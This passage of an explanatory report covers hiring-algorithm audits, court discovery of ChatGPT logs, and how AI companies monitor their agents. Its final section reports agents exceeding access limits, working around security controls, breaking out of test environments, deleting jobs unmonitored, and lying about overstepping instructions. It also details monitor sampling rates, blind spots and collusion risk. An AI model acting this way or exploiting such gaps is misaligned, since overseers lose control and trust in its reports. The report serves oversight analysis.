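| Every report, nobody else | +5 | −5 | Steals | None |
| 60% of those reported, 7% of the rest | −1.9 | −1 | Stays honest | None |

The company receives no reports under either policy, although the manager steals under one and is honest under the other. The company therefore can't infer from the lack of reports alone whether the manager is stealing. For their general model, Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove the stronger result that any given number of complaints under a single policy is compatible with any amount of corruption, from none to universal.

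A company can learn more by changing its investigation policy. The recommended approach is to investigate more often without a report until employees start reporting their managers, then to raise the rates of investigation with and without a report in the same proportion. Suppose the company doubles these rates, from 30% and 3.5% to 60% and 7%, in a comparable set of offices, and the share of employees reporting their manager falls from 12% to 5%. An investigation reveals as much about the informant as before, so fear of exposure can't explain the drop. In the model, corruption must have fallen by at least seven percentage points.

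Random external audits could supply the unprompted investigations. In Kofman and Lawarree's model, they keep the internal auditor from taking bribes to stay silent, and here they would also make it harder to tell whether an employee had reported something. But the company has to carry them out even when nobody has complained, which is when they are hardest to justify. Investigations also hurt honest managers in practice, and some employees will report a manager because of a personal grudge. If honest managers suffer enough from the unprompted investigations, they have less reason to stay honest, and corruption can rise.

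The model applies only if the manager can still retaliate after the investigation. ACFE reports that employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators in its survey, and a dismissed manager can threaten much less unless he still has friends at the company. Threats are most credible from people whom an investigation is unlikely to remove, who tend to be senior. Senior people also do the most damage, with a median loss of $475,000 in frauds by owners and executives, more than nine times the figure for ordinary employees.

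## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law by Wright and colleagues. The city relies mainly on complaints to enforce it, even though job applicants screened out by a program often don't know that one was used.

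### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to assess people for a job or promotion, and that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. A program that ranks CVs is an example. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, a tool meets this standard only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. A recruiter who gives the program's score and an interview equal weight therefore seems to fall outside the law. In practice, each employer decides whether its own tools are covered.

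An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must post a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

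Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance to employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have helped to build or use the tool, or hold a financial interest in either company. But the department doesn't approve auditors, and employers or vendors hire their own, as Gujarat's plants did before the reform. A New York auditor has less room to invent readings, because the job is mostly arithmetic on the client's data. A lenient auditor would more likely avoid asking what data the client left out.

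### The impact ratio

The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women on to an interview. The ratio is 1 for men and 0.6 (30/50) for women. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

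Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal a bias that does not appear in the separate figures. If a tool selects 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women, then men, women, white applicants and Black applicants all have a selection rate of 50%, and the ratios by sex and by race are all 1. But the ratio for white women and for Black men is 40/60, or 0.67.

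Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without violating the law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit is a form of disclosure, so it protects applicants only if someone reads it and can act on it.

### What the audit doesn't verify

The required calculations don't test whether the people a tool selects do the job better than those it rejects. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless for hiring, but it would score close to 1 for every large group. The calculations also don't cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

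The ratio also depends on which applicants are in the data. Normally these are records of the employer's past use of the tool, and the law has no specific requirement about how much of that history to include. An employer may limit the data to certain regions or periods if the published summary gives the source of the data, and the department says the audit should explain the limit. In this invented example, leaving out one region removes the whole disparity:

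| Applicants in the data | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.6 |
| The region left out | 300 of 600 | 100 of 600 | 0.33 |
| The data the auditor receives | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 1.0 |

If the employer discloses the omission, a careful reader will know that a region is missing but can't work out what the ratio would have been with it included. If the employer doesn't disclose it, the auditor is no more able to notice the gap than an accountant reading Saladin's sales log.

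Applicants who don't state their sex or race create another gap. The summary must report how many people are in an unknown category, but the auditor is not allowed to use software to guess which groups they belong to. Employers can also pool their records with those of other companies that use the same tool, even if those companies hire for different kinds of job. A large company's good ratio could then hide a small company's bad one. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data, for which the department has set no requirements.

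The rules leave much to the auditor's discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they don't settle how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence she should collect or how she should interpret it. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports. They note that even some auditors who have done this work say the audits are not full evaluations of hiring tools.

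### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, just under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The figures come from the law's first months of enforcement and reflect what a determined applicant could find at the time.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software. Others may have used it but decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law didn't apply because a human still made the decision. Employers in either group would post nothing, so an outsider can't tell them apart from employers that use a covered tool and ignore the law. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance.

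Unlike the students, the department had the power to tell these employers apart by asking them what software they used and how, and then checking the answers.

### The same 32 companies, reviewed twice

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, reported on the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff, who were external to the department, interviewed city officials, read the department's internal procedures and records, and called the city's 311 information line posing as members of the public with complaints about hiring tools.

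The department received two complaints about such tools from July 2023 to June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), a local news report. Poor call routing was part of the problem. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that three-quarters of the auditors' test calls never reached the department, and that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. But misrouted calls can't explain most of the shortage of complaints. If three-quarters of genuine complaints had been lost in the same way, the two received would imply only about eight attempts in two years, in a city of more than eight million people.

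The department had also reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. They attributed the difference to how the department had conducted its review, without using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the technical specialists in the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

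The comparison shows that looking for violations unprompted is of little use if the people looking don't know what to look for. It is weaker evidence of how many employers break the law, because nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations and some might turn out not to be violations. The 32 names also came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits, so the sample could not include an employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

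That selection gives employers a reason not to publish an audit. At $1,500 a day, a single violation lasting a year could cost $547,500. If an audit cost $20,000 (an invented figure), skipping it would save money on average only if the chance of the full penalty were below about 3.7%. But if applicants don't complain and officials review only published audits, an employer that publishes nothing faces a much smaller chance than that, while one that publishes a flawed audit gives inspectors evidence they could find.

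The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. The first claim is hard to believe because the department had few ways of finding such evidence. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including handling complaints better, monitoring the yearly audits, and using interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the potential violations in the Comptroller's report.

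### Why applicants rarely complain

Complaints work as a fire alarm only if the people affected can tell that something is wrong. The law requires employers to notify applicants about a tool, and an employer that breaks the law by giving no notice removes the main way applicants would find out about it. Under the department's guidance, a complaint should include the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who got no notice is unlikely to know.

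Even a lawful notice is easy to miss, because an employer may put one general statement in the jobs section of its website instead of mentioning the tool in each advertisement. In *New Research*, a summary of work with Cornell and the research institute Data & Society, Consumer Reports concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

An applicant who does find them still knows only her own result. She can't see who else applied, and she can't work out a group's selection rate from one rejection. She also has little to gain from complaining to the department, since a fine paid by the employer doesn't get her the job. A claim that the tool discriminated against her goes to a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights.

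Most applicants, unlike the employee in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, have nothing to report, so protecting their identities would do little. Before the Comptroller's audit, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mentioned the low number of complaints in testimony on a City Council bill and described its approach as "education-first". This may well help employers who want to comply, but it doesn't identify those unwilling to do so.

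### A larger department in 2026

In 2026, the mayor's preliminary budget cut the department's funding from $81.7 million to $74.7 million, and a deputy commissioner told the City Council that it took six months for a complaint to lead to an investigation, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani's Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch* (2026).

By autumn the city was expanding the department instead. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans for 71 new positions on top of a staff of 450, and a new research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. According to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), the department and two other city agencies declared on 1 October that a company can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an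 algorithm. The research division addresses part of the Comptroller's criticism, because the department would no longer have to borrow all its technical expertise. It is unclear whether the division's staff will spend much time on hiring tools, since they also have pricing, subscriptions and delivery apps to investigate.

Two proposals would give outsiders a larger role in enforcement. A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. The portal would fix the misdirected phone calls, but applicants would still have to know about a tool to report it. The proposed POWER Act, announced in October, would let individuals sue over unlawful business practices and let nonprofits sue on behalf of the public. If it covers breaches of Local Law 144, a nonprofit with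 its own researchers could bring cases that no single applicant has the means or motive to bring.

### What inspectors would need

Inspectors would first need to know which employers use the tools. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to register them, but the companies that sell the software know who their customers are. The Comptroller's staff found other leads in federal discrimination cases and in complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. The department could build a list from these sources and choose employers to inspect at random, whether or not they had posted an audit, so that posting nothing would no longer be the safest choice.

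An inspector would have to establish how each employer's recruiters use the scores, since that determines whether the law applies. An employer may have a written policy that a human decides, even though its recruiters never open the applications that the program ranks lowest. Records of which files they opened would be better evidence than the policy. The inspector could then compare the number of applicants in the published summary with the number in the employer's hiring system, which would show whether the summary left out a region or month.

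She could also run a fresh sample of applications through the tool and calculate the ratios again, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat went back to measure the chimneys again. She would need the vendor's cooperation, applicants whose sex and race are known, and the same version of the tool that the employer uses, with the same settings.

The department's $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash in September 2026 provides for a platform on which workers can send details of their trips directly to the department. Job applicants could similarly report their sex, their race and whether they got an interview, and the department could compare these reports with an employer's published ratios. Rejected applicants would probably respond more often than successful ones, so the figures would be too rough to prove a violation, but they could help the department decide which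 employers to inspect first.

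## Court orders for chatbot records

An inspector retesting a hiring tool would need help from the company that sells it. Someone who sues a company can ask a judge to order the company to help. A civil court is an external monitor because its judges work for neither side, but most of its evidence about a company comes from the company's own files.

### How a civil court tests a claim

In an American federal court, the plaintiff files a complaint stating what the defendant did and which law it broke. Once a company can expect a lawsuit, it must keep the relevant records and suspend any routine deletion. In the next stage, called discovery, each side demands documents and data from the other. Lawyers also question witnesses under oath in depositions before the trial, and a company has to name someone to answer on its behalf. Each side hires experts to analyse the data and challenges the other's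 analysis.

If the important facts are not in real dispute, a judge can decide the case without a trial, by summary judgment. Otherwise the case goes to trial, where witnesses testify and the other side's lawyers cross-examine them. A jury or judge then makes a finding.

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI, which develops the chatbot ChatGPT, and OpenAI's partner Microsoft. The newspaper alleged that OpenAI had copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated them to users. Several other publishers later joined the lawsuit. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

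The Times had itself found examples of ChatGPT repeating its articles, and it attached them to its complaint as Exhibit J. OpenAI later asked for the prompts behind those examples and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The request was reasonable because a copied article is weaker evidence if someone had to work hard to extract it. The examples could show that ChatGPT was able to copy an article, but finding out how often it did so for ordinary users required OpenAI's logs.

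### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI did not keep all of those logs, because users could delete their conversations or choose a temporary chat that OpenAI would not retain. In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, to make OpenAI preserve all of the logs. She refused, but she asked whether OpenAI could store the chats that users wanted deleted separately, or anonymize them.

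By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do this without an order, and the publishers had given Wang figures suggesting that it was deleting a significant number of chats. Her *Order* (2025) of 13 May therefore required OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if the user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

The order affected millions of people who were not involved in the lawsuit. OpenAI might now have to keep a conversation about an illness that a user had deleted, because a newspaper was suing over copyright. News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' later motion for sanctions against OpenAI, quotes a post by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the request inappropriate and promised to fight any demand that compromised users' privacy.

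Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the case, upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had been using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If he was right, the deleted chats would contain more copying than the rest, much as the orders missing from Saladin's sales log were the stolen ones.

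### Twenty million conversations

The publishers wanted a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, with names and other private details removed. The publishers accepted this but said they would keep asking for more. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. That would have exposed far fewer users, but the publishers could not have checked what the search had missed.

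Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She found that OpenAI had not explained why users needed protection beyond the removal of identifying details and the court's protective order, which restricts how the parties may use confidential evidence. She also cited a California case in which a judge had ordered another AI developer, Anthropic, to give music publishers an entire sample of five million records.

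Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but he considered users' privacy interest weaker here because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. But people who type a question into ChatGPT seldom expect a newspaper's experts to read it. Even with names removed, someone may still be recognisable from what she writes about her job and family. The court reduced the intrusion and accepted the rest so that the claim could be tested.

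OpenAI delivered the sample in December, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. News Plaintiffs quote Wang telling OpenAI at a hearing that it had added redactions "to the point that the data is unusable". A less redacted version arrived on 22 January, about a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complain that it still hid many of their names and web domains, which they needed for their searches.

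### Twenty-four copies

In October 2026 OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI added that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates.

Measuring something so rare takes a very large sample. In earlier arguments about sampling, OpenAI had relied on a California judge's use of Cochran's formula, a standard way to calculate how many records a sample needs. For 95% confidence it is

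*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

Here *p* is the expected rate and *e* is the acceptable margin of error. With a rate of 1.2 per million and a margin of 0.5 per million, *n* is about 18 million. At that rate, a sample of 100,000 conversations would most likely have contained no copies.

The formula works only for a random sample, and the publishers say this one was no longer random. By their account, OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had kept deleting logs, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. If deleted chats made up a tenth of all conversations and contained copying ten times as often as the others (both figures are invented), the true rate would be 2.28 per million, almost double the rate in the surviving chats. A bigger sample of surviving chats would not reveal the difference, and neither would agreement between the two sides'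 experts if they used the same sample.

The count also depends on when the conversations took place and how copying is defined. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. Such a filter can lower the rate of copying without changing what the model learned from the articles. A search for verbatim copies will miss close paraphrases.

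OpenAI's figure is still useful evidence because it gives the judge a rate, while Exhibit J contained only examples. But even at a rate as low as 1.2 per million, ten billion conversations would include 12,000 copies. The figure also has limited bearing on the publishers' motion for summary judgment, which covers only the copying of articles for training.

### Questioning the company's witness

OpenAI chose an employee, Vincent Monaco, to testify for it about its logs. He had said in a sworn statement in May 2025 that OpenAI's infrastructure had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers questioned him in January 2026. Wang found that he had not been "sufficiently or properly prepared" and that his answers and the pattern of objections had frustrated a fair examination, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases.

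She ordered a second deposition, which took place in April. News Plaintiffs say Monaco then admitted that OpenAI could search its logs, and that by June 2023 it had assembled 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. If this is accurate, the parties spent months discussing how hard it would be to search and anonymise conversations based partly on a false premise. But the public version of the motion leaves out much of his testimony, so outsiders have to rely heavily on the publishers' description.

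In July the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations in its defence and to find that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying. Federal rules allow a court to repair the harm when a party loses electronic records it should have kept. The court can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them.

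Most of the checks discussed so far could do little about missing records. A court may also be unable to recover a deleted log, but it can penalize the company that deleted it. That gives companies a reason to keep records that might embarrass them. The need to prove intent weakens this incentive, because a company can say it was following its normal deletion policy.

On 14 August, OpenAI denied both main accusations, arguing that it neither violated the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search for copyrighted material (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

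The central question, whether training on the articles was fair use, was also still open that autumn. The US Justice Department took OpenAI's side in September. In early November, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### Families who already had the chats

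Adam Raine was 16 when he took his own life, and in 2025 his parents, Matt and Maria, brought a lawsuit against OpenAI. They had the logs of his conversations with ChatGPT, and claimed that the chatbot had validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Because they had these logs, they did not need a court order to see the conversations. Bringing the case did not require strangers' conversations either, so the conflict over users' privacy was much smaller.

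A transcript like Adam's is direct evidence of how a deployed system behaved. It can show what the user wrote, what the chatbot replied and when, whether it suggested getting help, and whether its answers changed over weeks of conversation. A family could leave out passages that hurt its case, but if OpenAI has kept its logs, each side can check the other's record against its own.

The transcript does not establish why Adam died. OpenAI denies the Raines' allegations and says that, to the extent anyone can identify a cause, his misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. To decide what caused his death, a court has to consider what would probably have happened without the chatbot's replies, which requires evidence about the rest of his life, such as medical records and testimony from people who knew him.

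A lawsuit filed in October 2026 shows how such evidence can strengthen a transcript. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, stopped taking her medication and died in February. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for coming off it. The Times, which is separately suing OpenAI, reviewed her chat history and found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

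The medical examiner recorded a sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The complaint says a test found the drug in her body at about a fifth of the lowest usual therapeutic level. Her neurologist told the Times that he would not have considered reducing her dose. Together with the chats, this evidence links the alleged advice to her death more firmly than the chats could alone. She already worried that the drug was affecting her speech in job interviews, so her parents must still show that she would have continued the treatment without ChatGPT's advice. No court has ruled on their claims.

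Chats also reveal little about what a company knew. Wan's parents rely partly on OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, users cannot override the rules' ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority. This is evidence that OpenAI could have set a firmer limit, but to show that anybody there knew patients were getting dangerous answers, the parents would need test results, internal warnings or testimony from staff.

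The Times has obtained evidence of that kind in its own case. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* reports that filings made public in September 2026 quote Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, describing OpenAI's products as "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. In another exchange, a researcher told OpenAI's president about a "hack to get around nytimes paywall", and he replied "ah nice". The messages suggest that senior people knew of the risk to publishers and of a way past the paywall, but they don't prove that anyone used the hack to collect training data. OpenAI says it did not bypass paywalls.

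### What a lawsuit can't reach

The Raines and the Wans sued because someone had died, so their transcripts cannot show how often ChatGPT gives similar answers. The Times's sample might help estimate that, but it went to copyright experts under a protective order. Someone who ignores a dangerous answer usually has no injury to sue over, although a regulator or parliamentary inquiry might still investigate.

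Suing is also expensive and slow. The publishers say their sanctions motion followed at least 14 other motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences, far more than most injured users could pay for. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model Wan had used, from the consumer version of ChatGPT the day after she died, and her parents sued more than eight months later. A judgment could compensate them and influence later products, but it would come too late to correct GPT-4o.

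Much of the evidence may never become public. A settlement can end a case before the court makes any finding, which is why Dyck and colleagues had to call the company frauds they studied "alleged". In the Times case, the underlying company documents remained sealed or redacted at OpenAI's and Microsoft's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'*. The public could read the remarks that the Times's lawyers chose to quote, but often not the messages around them.

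Even so, courts can get evidence that other outsiders cannot. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over pages from its president's journal and 20 million conversations, and a reporter has no power to demand either. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for lies. When a court reaches a judgment, it normally publishes its reasons, so people outside the case can examine them.

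However, a court can only compel a company to produce records that still exist. Wang issued the preservation order more than 16 months after the Times sued, and according to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI says nobody can recover the logs it deleted.

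## How AI companies monitor their own agents

AI companies monitor their agents internally by reading their logs. A company can read these logs the same day and can sometimes stop an agent in the middle of a task, whereas a court sees them only after somebody has sued. There is so much to read that other AI models do most of the reading.

### The records of one task

Suppose a furniture retailer uses an AI agent to refund customers it charged twice for delivery. The retailer is the deployer, and the model runs on the developer's servers. An employee types an instruction to find September's double charges and refund them, up to $50 each. The agent first produces a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before it answers or acts. It then makes tool calls, which are requests to other software, to search the orders and issue the refunds. The payment system moves the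 money, and the agent reports that it has refunded 212 customers.

| Record | Who writes it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The retailer's employee | The retailer, with a copy at the developer |
| Chain of thought | The AI agent | The developer; the retailer may get only a summary |
| Tool calls | The AI agent writes the request, other software writes the result | Both |
| Refunds and account changes | The payment system | The retailer and its bank |
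| Final report | The AI agent | Both |

The AI agent can't edit the bank's record, so that record is the best check on the agent's final report. If the bank recorded 230 refunds, the report's figure of 212 is wrong, whatever the chain of thought contains. The retailer's own order database is equally good evidence only if the agent has no permission to change it.

The developer can't see the bank account, and the retailer may never see the full chain of thought. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has summarised the chain of thought by default since Claude Opus 4 so that rivals can't easily train their own models on it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report of the same name. Some customers have also arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, but the company now intends to keep data from its most capable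 models for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

An AI agent's actions can also leave records with people outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which staff told a model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The task's public instructions said to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model got around its access restrictions to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it and used the result in their own work.

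### From log to response

Anthropic has published the most detail on how it reviews its logs. Anthropic (2025) already included automatic review of the use of Claude Code, its coding agent, in a pilot risk report, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave sampling rates and test results. Two monitors, both Claude models, read the logs of the company's own staff after the work is done. The first reads only what the AI agent wrote, including its chain of thought. The second also reads the prompt, which contains the instruction and usually the session so far. The rates were much the same in the August report:

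| Internal use of Claude | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Text with a chain of thought, from the most common agent software | The AI agent's text | All |
| Other text with a chain of thought and signs of tool use | The AI agent's text | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from the most common agent software | Prompt and text | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and text | 0.2% |
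| Everything else | Prompt and text | 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads whatever the first one flags. It has a more than 25% chance of reading part of a long session, because each tool call is another opportunity for selection. If a session contains ten consequential calls and the selections are independent, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of them (1 − 0.75¹⁰). At a selection rate of 0.2%, the chance is 2%.

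In April each monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it read. A second stage discards common kinds of false alarm and summarises the remaining flags. The discarding removes 95% of the second monitor's flags. Researchers read about 50 sessions a week. If one looks serious, staff report it on the company's Slack and decide how much effort it deserves. They may reverse the AI agent's changes, search for similar cases, tighten security or change how they train the next model. Anthropic says it is less likely to pursue rare failures that have no clear path to a major incident, and it has not evaluated how well its investigations work.

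The monitoring found several cases of dishonesty that nobody had noticed otherwise. Anthropic reported that the model it was assessing, Claude Mythos Preview, lied about overstepping its instructions or tried to make the overstepping harder to notice in fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs (two in a million). However, this figure includes only the cases that the monitoring detected.

The second stage also misses real cases. Twice the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both exchanges, but the second stage didn't pass them on, probably because it focuses on more dangerous behaviour. When staff inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four.

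Reading logs afterwards is adequate for mistakes that someone can undo, such as a wrong refund, but not for a published secret. In July OpenAI described a monitor that can act sooner. The company had paused access to a model built to work alone for very long periods after staff tried it out and it took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't revealed. Many existing controls judged one action at a time, so they could miss a series of individually acceptable steps that added up to something nobody would have approved. The new monitor reads the whole session. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

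OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no figures, and the model may not have misbehaved in the same way on the replay. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access, but it relied partly on the same monitor to detect any.

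In OpenAI's system, the user who requested the task also reviews the alert. She knows best what she asked for, but a pause delays her work, which gives her some reason to approve it without checking closely. Anthropic's newer control for its test environments leaves less to the user. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a classifier blocks an attempt to break out of the environment before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic added the control after its review, begun on 23 July, found intrusions dating back to April.

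By September, OpenAI was monitoring all tool use by outside customers of GPT-6 Astra, its newest model, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). For use inside the company, it monitors full sessions, including the chain of thought. OpenAI says the monitoring takes significant computing power.

### Ten thousand flags for ninety real cases

Even a monitor that reads everything has trouble picking out rare misconduct. Take one million sessions, of which 100 are bad, and a monitor that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

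real cases flagged = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

The monitor raises 10,089 flags, of which 90, or 0.9%, are correct. At ten minutes each, reading every flagged session would take one person about 1,680 hours, most of a working year. The reader would still not see the other ten bad sessions, because the monitor didn't flag them.

There are so many false alarms because nearly all the sessions are innocent. Catching all 100 bad sessions would raise the share of correct flags to only 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 8%. For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one innocent session in 11,000.

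A second stage like Anthropic's can do much of this work. Suppose it discards 95% of all flags but keeps four out of five real cases, as in the test with five transcripts. About 504 flags remain, of which 72 are right, or one in seven. That is a far better use of a reviewer's time, but the company now catches 72 bad sessions instead of 90. (Five transcripts are too few to show that the true figure is four in five.)

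The number of flags is also a poor measure of misconduct, because the same monitor would raise 10,000 flags, only 89 fewer, if there were no bad sessions. Staff can't easily count the missed cases by reading sessions at random, because only about one in ten samples of 1,000 would include a bad one. Planting known cases works better, but it only measures the kinds of misconduct that someone thought to plant.

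People who see a hundred false alarms for every real case may also begin to dismiss flags too quickly. Anthropic found a similar problem in a related system that checks the tasks used to train its models. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated monitors' flags, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

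When Claude models monitor Claude agents, another worry is collusion, in which the monitor systematically covers for the agent. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering, which is reasonable evidence against systematic collusion. But two similar models could also overlook the same thing without colluding, in which case the second adds little to the chance of detection.

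### Sessions that nobody logged

All these calculations assume that the session was logged. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no record to confirm this. The agents started by the first one had run without the usual permission checks, which new controls would very probably have prevented. At the time of the report, monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all work on sensitive clusters, though at the end of August Anthropic said it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents.

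A company that keeps transcripts can still check them for misuse after its monitoring fails. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for the contractors who rate its models' answers, which affected about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the same setting also stopped the system from recording flags, so nothing reached review. But Anthropic had kept transcripts, and it later ran a new classifier over them. The classifier flagged 62 transcripts, not counting those from deliberate testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse.

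### Is the chain of thought a faithful record?

Tool calls show what an AI agent did, and the chain of thought may show why. In one case in OpenAI's July post, the model wrote, both in its chain of thought and in comments to the user, that it was working around a security control. A reviewer with only the tool calls would have had to infer this.

A fully faithful chain of thought reflects the calculations that led to the action. A model's chain of thought may not be faithful, because the model can reach a decision through internal calculations that never appear in its text. Monitoring requires a weaker property, which OpenAI calls monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's definition, the extent to which the chain of thought "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior".

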